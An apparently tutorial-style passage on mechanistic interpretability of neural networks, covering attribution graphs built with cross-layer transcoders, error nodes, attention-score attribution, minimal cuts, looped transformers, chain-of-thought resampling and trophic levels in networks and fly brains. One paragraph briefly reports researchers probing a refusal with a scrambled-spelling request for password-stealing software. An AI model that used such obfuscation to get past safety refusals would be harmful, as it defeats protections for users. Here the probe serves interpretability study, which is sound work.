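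Suppose an attention head reads two positions whose values are the numbers 1 and 0. On one prompt the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.9. On another prompt the values are the same but the attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the output is 0.1. The whole change of 0.8 comes from the attention weights, so an analysis that holds the attention weights fixed predicts no change.

More generally, if the weights go from $\alpha_i$ to $\alpha_i'$ and the values from $v_i$ to $v_i'$, the output changes by

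$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,(v_i' - v_i) + \sum_i (\alpha_i' - \alpha_i)\,v_i'.$$

With frozen weights, only the first sum remains. When both weights and values change, how much of the change in output you attribute to each also depends on which you change first. Suppose the first value in the example drops from 1 to 0.5 on the second prompt, and the output falls from 0.9 to 0.05. If you change the values first, they account for 0.45 of the drop and the weights for 0.40. If you change the weights first, they account for 0.80 and the values for 0.05.

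Researchers accept this cost because fixed weights make the head's output a plain weighted sum, which they can divide exactly among its sources.

### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how much each part of a computation contributed to a model's output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

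Most of the nodes are features from a *transcoder*, which takes an MLP's input and reconstructs the MLP's output. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites a layer's activations. A researcher can then follow a feature's effect past the MLP without dealing with the MLP's nonlinear units.

A related tool, the *crosscoder*, uses one set of features to describe several layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues combined the two ideas in a *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

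$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features. The method then has five steps:

1. Replace all the MLPs with the CLT. This gives a *replacement model*, which still computes its own attention.
2. Choose one prompt. Freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the original model, along with the *normalisation denominators*, the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before reading it.
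3. Add the CLT's reconstruction errors back as constants. The result is the *local replacement model*.
4. Draw a graph with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times the total weight of the direct routes between them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if this total passes a threshold.
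5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output through all paths, direct and indirect.

At step 1, using the research model's largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had limited these prompts to cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. After step 3 the match is exact, but only because the errors make up any difference, so it is not evidence that the features describe what the model does.

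One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote that word's initial in the right place, then to features that promote "DAG". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph can't show.

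Pruning with the default settings also removes about nine in ten nodes, while keeping roughly 80% of the influence on the output. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the published diagrams show hand-picked parts, with similar features grouped together. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognises a maths problem.

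### Errors as unexplained inputs

An error node in an attribution graph has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it affects later features while its own value is left unexplained. These errors are sizeable, with an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model's largest CLT and 21.7% for Haiku's.

Two scores measure how much the errors matter. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the prompt. In one graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error nodes. A graph for the same prompt from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had nearly the same completeness score (0.78) but a replacement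 score of 0.37.

The two scores can diverge because losses compound along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, you can trace 64% of the influence back over two steps, but only 41% over four. CLT graphs have shorter paths, which helps explain their advantage.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) had earlier used error nodes alongside sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder splits an activation $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, and the circuit includes both. Suppose $x$ is 5, the features account for 4 of it, and a later unit responds only to values above 4.5. Without the error, the unit does not respond. Including $\varepsilon$ as a node lets a researcher discover that the error matters, but not what information it carries.

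Errors sometimes hide the part of the computation that researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They note that the CLT probably reconstructs such unusual text badly. A graph may therefore be least informative on the inputs people most want to investigate.

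The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question it should decline, a researcher needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", so they again needed a contrast input.

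### When one node stands for several layers

A CLT also simplifies the network by merging repeated steps. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so a signal that stays the same size becomes relatively weaker. Several layers may amplify the signal in turn to keep it readable. Ordinary transcoders represent each amplification with a separate feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven nodes, all Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced these with features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

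This makes the graph easier to read, but it can remove steps that the network takes. Suppose the first MLP writes a number $x$ to the residual stream, and the second reads $x$ and writes $2x$. A single CLT feature can reproduce both outputs by writing $x$ at the first layer and $2x$ at the second. The reconstruction is perfect on every normal input, but the graph shows both outputs coming from one feature and omits the first output's effect on the second. If you erase the first MLP's output, the real second MLP reads 0 and writes 0, while the CLT feature still writes $2x$.

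Something like this may have happened with Copenhagen. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also occurs in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents that model.

Only interventions on the original model can detect such differences, and Ameisen and colleagues got mixed results from them. They ablated the features in 20 graphs one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another according to the graph and the measured effect. They also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about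 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

The sizes of the effects diverged most, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators caused this. If the residual stream is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, so the next component receives $(0.6, 0.8)$ after normalisation. If an intervention raises the 4 to 10, normalisation reduces the first number the component receives from 0.6 to 0.29, even though the intervention didn't change the 3. With the denominator frozen at 5, that number stays at 0.6.

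The interventions also kept attention frozen at its original values, so a direct edge from one feature to the next is almost certain to pass the test, because the intervention uses the same weights that produced the edge. The effects further along are the informative ones. For the prompt "36+59=", suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 weakened the later features for sums ending in 5, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The features for the approximate size of the sum were mostly unaffected. This supports the separate paths that the graph shows for the last digit and the rough total.

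### Why the model attends where it does

Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which frozen attention made the graph "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects option B to the answer "B" without showing how the model selected that option.

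Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, moved this part of the boundary by explaining the attention scores as well. Leaving aside scaling and positional effects, a score is the product $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions and $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's weights. If you write each vector as a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score becomes

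$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "looking for a name" at one position and "name of an aunt or uncle" at the other.

To use these scores in a graph, the researchers also had to know which heads carried each edge. Edges in a CLT graph can span many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer's attention, five layers allow $13^5$ routes, or about 371,000, without counting the different positions they could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The new graphs explain more about attention, but without transcoders the effects through the MLPs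 are no longer linear, so attributions through the MLPs are less dependable.

In the Aunt Sally case, the researchers found two stages. Earlier heads carried information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, marking it as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

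For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. How the model recognised 1945 as correct is still unclear, because error nodes hide the relevant inputs from other positions.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, in a second prompt, whether it is red. They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Similar noun and banana features fed into the answer in both cases. As in the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the main difference was in the attention, specifically in which heads carried those features. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't, and each group produced a different signal.

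Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, again without clear evidence that the model first worked out the sum. The original graphs could not have shown this method of checking, because they combined all the heads and treated their attention as given.

A position's attention score still doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of other positions. A score of 2 gives a position a weight of 0.88 if the only other position scores 0, but 0.12 if the other position scores 4. Kamath and colleagues can break down the other positions' scores too, but they have to find the important positions by hand.

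Heads can also compensate for one another. To stop the model repeating "Sally", the researchers had to change about 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally take over when earlier ones stop attending. If so, freezing makes the changed heads look more important than they are.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the few directions through which tokens pass on the information that determines where a head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features and reports how much of a score they leave unexplained. Naming a head after its role on one prompt is a further problem, since Kamath and colleagues expect heads to have other roles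 on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is an interactive tool for investigating what individual heads do.

### Is an attribution graph an explanation of the computation?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a full explanation should be an algorithm that you can run from input to output and that works in essentially the same way as the network. An attribution graph wouldn't meet this standard even if it covered attention and had no error nodes. It records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so you can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

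The output unit of the four-bit network, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, illustrates the difference. When both bits are 1, a small change in either one changes the output by the same amount, so gradient attribution assigns 1 to each. A unit that computes $a + b - 1$ without the ReLU has the same attributions at this input. But when both bits are 0, the unit with the ReLU outputs 0 and the one without it outputs −1. The attributions computed when both bits are 1 therefore don't show which unit the network contains.

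Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the influence itself, as they do in edge attribution patching. Bushnaq and colleagues mention attention heads that put nearly all their weight on one position. Suppose that position scores 10 and the only other position scores 0, so that the first has a weight of 0.99995. Small changes in its score then barely affect its weight. Based on the gradient, lowering the score from 10 to 0 should reduce the weight by about 0.0005, but the actual reduction is about 0.5.

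Bushnaq and colleagues apply the objection to their own work. They split a model's weights into simple pieces and draw attribution graphs with those pieces as nodes, but they describe the resulting explanations as incomplete. They still consider the graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. To go beyond that picture, they want to study how the pieces interact inside nonlinear units. Their preliminary results suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

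The objection applies less directly to CLT graphs. The local replacement model connects its nodes by a known rule, which adds up the incoming edges and applies the feature's threshold. With the underlying weights and thresholds, you could calculate how that model responds to a change in one feature. But this works only for the prompt the graph was built on. For a new prompt, you have to get the attention weights, denominators and errors from the original model again.

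Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally, but the ultimate goal is a circuit whose parts and connections hold for all inputs. They also warn that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the model's. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same concern about replacement models in general, which are often much wider than the original network and can perform computations that its architecture could not.

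One way to get beyond single prompts is to study the weights between CLT features directly, since these don't depend on the input. Most are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them that has no effect because they are never active together. The results were clearer when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" feed into features for sums ending in 5, whatever the other digits are. This comes closer to a general rule for addition, but these weights cover only effects within a single token position, so they don't explain how attention brings the two numbers together at the equals sign.

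## Where is the intermediate representation when signals skip layers or loop back?

The four-bit network from the first section has a clean layer because every signal passes through $a$ and $b$ on its way to the output. It loses that layer if we add a single edge from $x_1$ to the output unit, which then computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b + x_1 - 1)$. The inputs 0001 and 1101 produce the same activation in every hidden unit, because in both the first two bits match and the last two are 01. But the output is 0 for 0001 and 1 for 1101, so no set of hidden units, even all six, separates the input from the output.

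The values $x_1$, $a$ and $b$ do separate them. They have eight joint states, which is still fewer than the sixteen inputs, but one of the three values is a raw input that the network has to carry forward. We could restore the layers by adding to each hidden layer a unit that only copies $x_1$. The second hidden layer would then hold exactly $x_1$, $a$ and $b$. We can pad any graph without loops by copying each value forward until the last node that uses it. A network with skip connections therefore always has cuts, but they may be very wide.

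### How small can a cut be?

Menger's theorem, a 1927 result in graph theory, gives the size of the smallest cut. To apply it, we add a start node that feeds all the inputs. The smallest number of nodes we have to remove to break every path from the start node to the output equals the largest number of paths between them that share no other nodes. If there are three such paths, we have to remove at least one node from each, so we need to remove at least three. By the theorem, if three is the largest number of such paths, removing three nodes is enough.

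The original four-bit network has two separate paths, one through $a$ and one through $b$, so its smallest cut has two nodes. With the extra edge, $x_1$ has a path of its own, while $x_2$ can still reach the output through $a$ and $x_3$ through $b$. That makes three paths, so the smallest cut has three nodes.

A densely connected graph has many separate paths. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and fully connected hidden layers of 50 units has 50 paths that share no hidden units, so every cut has at least 50 nodes. If every input also feeds the output directly, the smallest cut is the 1,000 inputs themselves, which doesn't help explain how the network computes its output.

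The theorem counts nodes and treats weak and strong edges alike. If fifty units vary along only two directions, two numbers describe everything they pass on. So a dense graph has no small cut made of units, but it could still have a small intermediate representation made of directions. A researcher who accepts a small error could also find a smaller cut by ignoring edges that have almost no influence when the network runs on the tested inputs.

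In densely connected convolutional networks, a design for image recognition, each layer in a block reads the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block, so the representation gets wider with each layer. In DenseNet-121, a common version, the first block starts with 64 channels, each a map of the whole image, and each of its six layers adds 32 more, for a total of 256. A transition layer then compresses these to 128. The designers added transition layers to keep the network to a manageable size, but because every path goes through them, they are also an obvious place for a researcher to look for an intermediate representation.

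### The residual stream as a cut

An ordinary transformer has no such bottleneck in the middle. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) defines the residual stream as a table with one vector for each position in the text. The whole table is a cut between any two blocks, but a very large one. In Llama 3.1 70B, each vector has 8,192 dimensions, so the cut for a 1,000-token prompt contains about 8.2 million numbers.

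After the last attention step, the vector at the final position is a cut, because the next token depends on the prompt only through that vector. Before that step, the vector at a single position isn't a cut, because attention in later blocks can still bring in information from other positions. The output of a single block isn't a cut either, because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier blocks past it.

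Nina expects each component to respond to only a few directions in the stream. If so, a component's input could be easy to describe, but the cut might still be wide because it has to include the inputs to all the later components.

### Do layers act as separate steps?

If each layer did a distinct job and passed on a finished result, a researcher would know where to look for the intermediate representation. One way to test whether layers work like this is to delete them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reviews work from 2016 on image networks, which found that networks with skip connections still work after losing a layer, while similar networks without them do not. In the same experiment on transformers, only the first layer turned out to be crucial.

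Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, leaving the residual stream to carry the signal past the missing layer, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original's top predictions. Removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so a layer can often still function one position earlier or later.

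These results suggest that not every middle layer needs the exact output of the one before it. Lad and colleagues propose that skip connections let training build an ensemble of many shallow subnetworks, so that losing one does limited damage. At the low end of their range, though, deleting one layer changed more than a quarter of the predictions. Their figures are also averages over many tokens, which could hide a layer that matters greatly for a few.

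From these experiments and others, they propose four stages:

1. *Detokenization* combines nearby tokens into words and names.
2. *Feature engineering* builds up properties of the text.
3. *Prediction ensembling* turns those properties into candidate next tokens.
4. *Residual sharpening* removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

Part of the evidence comes from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half of the models, this prediction got little closer to the final one. Units that promote particular tokens became more common around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through. In the last layers, units that suppress tokens outnumbered those that promote them.

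Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that more than one stage can happen at once. The stages therefore describe what a region of the network mostly does, without identifying a layer where one step is complete and the next can begin.

Csordás and colleagues tested which later computations use a layer's output. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time at all positions up to a chosen point, and measured the change at the positions after that point. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few at the very top. But these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the same position.

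Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the stream at one position and layer with an average that carried no specific information. On an arithmetic problem, every token in the problem mattered until about the middle of the model, and hardly at all after that. If this holds more widely, the positions where the model produces its answer are nearly a cut by themselves from the middle layers onward, and the researcher can ignore the rest of the table. The experiment covered individual prompts, and the pattern was less clear on a question that required combining two facts.

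Csordás and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in later layers, but found no sign that problems with more steps use more layers or that later steps happen in later layers. Neither the difficulty of a maths problem nor the number of facts in a question changed how deep the relevant computation went. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. A result found at layer 20 of one model might be spread over layers 35 to 45 of another.

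Protein models, which process sequences of amino acids, behave similarly. In *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping an early layer usually changed later layers a lot, while skipping a late one changed them little. In a model with 15 billion parameters, a large fraction of the second half could be skipped with little effect on later layers. Models that don't generate their output from left to right also had a region of early layers where skipping a layer had little effect.

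### Unrolling a recurrent network

A *recurrent network* reads its input one piece at a time and feeds its own activations back to itself. Its state $h_t$ after step $t$ depends on the previous state and the new input:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1},\, x_t).$$

To remove the loop from the graph, you *unroll* it in time by drawing a separate copy of every unit for each step, so that all edges point forward. The full state at step $t$ is a cut between the inputs the network has received so far and everything it computes afterwards. Later inputs enter the later steps directly, as $x_1$ did through the extra edge.

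We can compute the four-bit function $y = (x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4)$ this way, reading one bit at a time. The minimum information the state must hold changes from step to step.

| Bits read | What the state must record | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 2 |
| 2 | $a$ | 2 |
| 3 | whether $a$ is 0 and, if it isn't, the value of $x_3$ | 3 |
| 4 | $y$ | 2 |

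If $a$ is 0, the answer is 0 and the network can discard the rest. If $a$ is 1, the fourth bit determines the answer directly, so the network never has to represent $b$. It computes the same function as the layered network with only one of the two intermediate results.

A table like this describes a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. In 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues extracted such machines from small recurrent networks trained to recognise strings of symbols that follow simple rules. They divided each unit's range into a few equal intervals, which cut the activation space into boxes. They then fed the network strings, recorded which box each symbol led to, and merged boxes that behaved alike. Some of the resulting machines classified new strings better than the networks they came from, so an extracted machine can describe the rule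 well without reproducing the network's mistakes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, see this work as a forerunner of circuit discovery in language models.

The number of boxes grows quickly. With 100 units and two intervals per unit, there are $2^{100}$ boxes. David Sussillo and Omri Barak took a different approach in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They looked for *fixed points*, states that the network would stay in if its input didn't change. Starting from many states, they minimised the speed

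$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

written here for a network that updates in steps, with the input $x$ held constant. The speed is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point, where the state lingers. Close to such a point, a linear approximation shows which small disturbances die out and which grow.

One of their networks had to store three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually zero but sometimes sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. The network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. When a pulse arrived, the saddle points steered the state from one corner to another. Between pulses, the intermediate representation was three bits, even though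 the state had far more than three dimensions.

Linear approximation around fixed points works well when a network settles between inputs. The approximation is accurate only in a small region around each fixed point, and the state may never enter such a region if the input changes at every step.

### Transformers that reuse their layers

Some recent language models loop through the same group of layers several times before producing a token, which adds computation without adding weights. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) presents one such model, Huginn, as a proof of concept and reports that extra loops greatly improve its performance on reasoning tasks.

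*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) unrolls Huginn to examine its states. The model has two opening blocks, four blocks that repeat, and two closing blocks. With 16 loops, a token passes through $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ blocks. The output of the opening blocks feeds the first repeated block in every loop, which is called *input injection*. So a cut between two loops must include the injected input as well as the looped state, as with $x_1$ in the four-bit network.

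Injection also affects whether the loop settles. Suppose a loop holds one number and computes $z \leftarrow 0.5z + 3$. Starting from 0, it goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and it approaches 6 from any starting value. The injected 3 determines where it ends up, and the starting value fades because the factor 0.5 is below 1.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured the equivalent factor for three ordinary models that researchers had converted to loop, including a version of Llama, and found it was between 0.45 and 0.52. This analysis ignores the nonlinear part of the update and doesn't apply to models such as Huginn that normalise the residual stream itself.

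Blayney and colleagues then ran four looped models on 256 school maths problems and compared each layer's state with its state after 128 loops. In Huginn, the converted Llama and a model called Parcae, the state at each repeated layer quickly settled at a different point, so the model then repeated the same cycle of states in every loop. The states in the fourth model, Ouro, which has no input injection, kept drifting.

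Each loop also went through recognisable stages. In Ouro, the way attention spread across earlier tokens during one loop resembled the pattern over the whole depth of an ordinary Llama model, although Ouro had been trained with loops from the start. The researchers knew of no ordinary model with a pattern like Huginn's. In a looped model, a state's position within the loop is therefore a better guide to what it contains than the total number of blocks before it. Once the state has settled, more loops add nothing new, so counting each one as a further step of reasoning would be wrong.

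Lu and colleagues looked for such steps directly. They gave Huginn problems such as 2×3+1 and told it to answer without writing out its working. If the model first computed 6 and then 7, the token "6" should become prominent in its states before "7" does. They used 67 problems that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both tokens rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer ranked higher from the start. In most examples, the intermediate result briefly ranked higher around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues leave this reversal unexplained.

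The result depends on how you read the states. The logit lens and a "coda lens", which first passes a state through the model's closing blocks, gave different tokens for the same state. After the fourth repeated block, the logit lens gave tokens such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first repeated block, the logit lens gave digits instead. Choosing a lens therefore means choosing an alignment map. A researcher using only the coda lens would have found almost no numbers after either of the first two repeated blocks, and one using only the logit lens would have found almost none after the fourth.

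Neither lens involves an intervention, so the model may still use the 6 even though these tests show it isn't easy to read at the expected time. Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching as the next step. Their performance figures make long hidden reasoning less likely in this model, however. On a standard set of school maths problems, going from 4 to 32 loops raised accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further loops didn't help. When the model could write out its steps, it scored 24.9% under the stricter of two scoring rules.

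Loops can support step-by-step computation on suitable tasks. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) traced how training examples influence individual loops of a small model. A repeating pattern in that influence led to an interpretable circuit, and the paper concludes that looped transformers can implement finite-state algorithms for specific kinds of problem. These algorithms are similar to the automata that Giles extracted.

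### Generated text as a cut

Most language models loop in a different way. Each forward pass (one run of the network) produces one token, which is added to the text that the next pass reads. The text so far is a complete cut between one pass and the next. If you stop the model, keep only the text and restart it, it gives the same probabilities for the next token. Software usually stores internal vectors from earlier positions to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the text.

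People can read this cut, but a model's written reasoning is not necessarily a record of its computation. The full text is a cut because it includes the original question, which is the full input, and the full input is always a cut. The reasoning alone is not a cut, because a model can write ten lines of working and then answer from the question alone, as though an edge ran straight from the question to the answer. The text also shows only the outcome of each pass, and a later pass can use results computed at earlier positions that were never written down.

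To find out which written steps matter, you have to change them. Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025). For each sentence in a model's reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from the text just before it, writing a new sentence in its place. They set aside replacements that meant nearly the same thing as the original, then compared the final answers from the rest with those from continuations that kept the original sentence. Unlike deleting a sentence, replacing it this way leaves text that the model could have written itself.

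Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the largest effects, while sentences that carried out a calculation usually had smaller ones. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero drops out. A sentence proposing to check the result by converting the number to decimal made the correct answer much more likely.

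A small effect is harder to interpret, because the calculation in a sentence may be unnecessary, or the model may redo it in the next sentence when the first one changes. The method also intervenes only on the text, so it can show that a plan changed the answer but not how the network arrived at the plan.

### Giving depth to a graph without layers

In a layered network, a node's depth is its layer number. When edges skip layers or loop back, depth needs another definition. Ecologists have long had a similar problem with food webs, in which a predator may eat both plants and animals that eat plants. They assign each species a *trophic level*, which measures its height above the bottom of the food chain and doesn't have to be a whole number.

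The older definition needs at least one node with no incoming edges. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, proposed one that works for any directed graph. It chooses the levels so that each edge climbs as close to one level as possible. If the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, and $W$ is the total weight of all the edges, the levels $h$ minimise

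$$F(h) = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i \to j} w_{ij}\,\bigl(h_j - (h_i + 1)\bigr)^2.$$

The minimum value of $F$ is the network's *trophic incoherence*. It is 0 if every edge goes up exactly one level, as in a strictly layered network, and 1 if the edges have no overall direction.

In a network with three nodes and edges A→B, B→C and A→C, all of weight 1, the path through B would put C two levels above A, but the direct edge would put it one level above. With A at level 0, the best compromise puts B at 2/3 and C at 4/3. The level difference across each edge then differs from 1 by 1/3, so the incoherence is 1/9.

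We can use levels to choose where to cut. For any height with the inputs below it and the output above it, the nodes below that height with an edge to a node above it form a cut, because every path from the inputs to the output has to cross that height. In the four-bit network with the extra edge from $x_1$, and with all weights equal to 1, the output has level 3, $a$ has level 8/3 and $b$ has level 2. A height just below 3 gives the smallest cut, which is $x_1$, $a$ and $b$. A height of 2.5 gives a cut of four nodes, because $a$ is above that height, so the two units that feed it replace it.

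In the example, $a$ and $b$ play the same part in the calculation, each comparing a pair of bits, but one edge elsewhere in the graph puts them on different levels. Trophic levels describe the wiring, so two nodes on the same level need not belong to the same step of the calculation. If a network has negative weights, the researcher also has to decide how to convert them into the positive weights that the definition requires.

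Loops are harder still. In a simple ring, where each node feeds the next and the last feeds the first, all nodes get the same level and the incoherence is 1, as *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) notes. Most real networks are less extreme. MacKay and colleagues found an incoherence of 0.08 for the food web of an estuary and 0.63 for trade between sectors of the US economy. In the trade network, every sector buys from every other, but the unequal flows still gave an overall direction, from finance and business services towards healthcare and construction. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) applies the same definition to brain models.

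### Depth in the brain of a fly larva

In a brain, a neuron can receive the same signal along short and long routes. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped all the connections in the brain of a fruit fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. To order the neurons from input to output, they used an algorithm that, like trophic levels, gives each neuron one score and penalises connections that run backwards or between very different scores. They also simulated how a signal might spread, with a method they call a *signal cascade*:

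1. Activate a chosen set of neurons, such as those for smell.
2. Give each synapse from an active neuron a 5% chance of activating the neuron it reaches. Ten synapses between the same two neurons make activation about 40% likely.
3. Switch off the neurons that were active, and don't let them become active again in that run.
4. Repeat for up to eight steps, stopping wherever the signal reaches an output neuron.
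5. Run the whole simulation 1,000 times and record how often each neuron was active at each step.

A trophic level gives each neuron a single number, but a cascade gives it a range of arrival times. The shortest route from the senses to any output neuron had at most three connections, yet signals generally crossed three to six connections to reach the neurons that control the body. On average, these neurons received signals from each sense through routes of three different lengths. Winding and colleagues compare the shortcuts to skip connections in artificial networks. An intermediate representation taken after the third connection, for example, would therefore contain signals at quite different stages of processing.

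In the brain, 41% of neurons take part in loops of up to five connections each way, but the loops are unevenly spread. When a neuron delivers teaching signals for learning, on average 57% of the neurons downstream of it send signals back. For neurons that encode smells and other stimuli in the learning centre, the figure is 0.1%. So a layered description might suit one part of the brain and fail in another.

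Which neurons count as outputs is also a choice in this network. Of the neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord, 37% also connect to other neurons in the brain, possibly to pass on a copy of the motor command. Ending the cascade at these neurons treats them as outputs, although they also feed back into the computation.

The cascades use only synapse counts, so they don't distinguish excitatory connections from inhibitory ones. Experiments had confirmed working routes of only up to five connections. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* also traces routes from input to output, in the adult fly brain with its 139,255 neurons. Such maps show which routes a signal could take, but not which neurons hold an intermediate result for a particular behaviour.

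## How can a subnetwork be found without choosing a layer?

When signals skip layers or loop back, the units that work together may sit in several layers. A researcher can look for a group of units or weights that belong together, whichever layers they are in. This helps only if the network has such groups. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, contrasts understanding a network as a set of features with understanding it as a program with several steps. The program view seems to require *modularity*, meaning that parts of the network are independent enough to study one at a time and that each does a recognisable job.

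### The argument from interfaces

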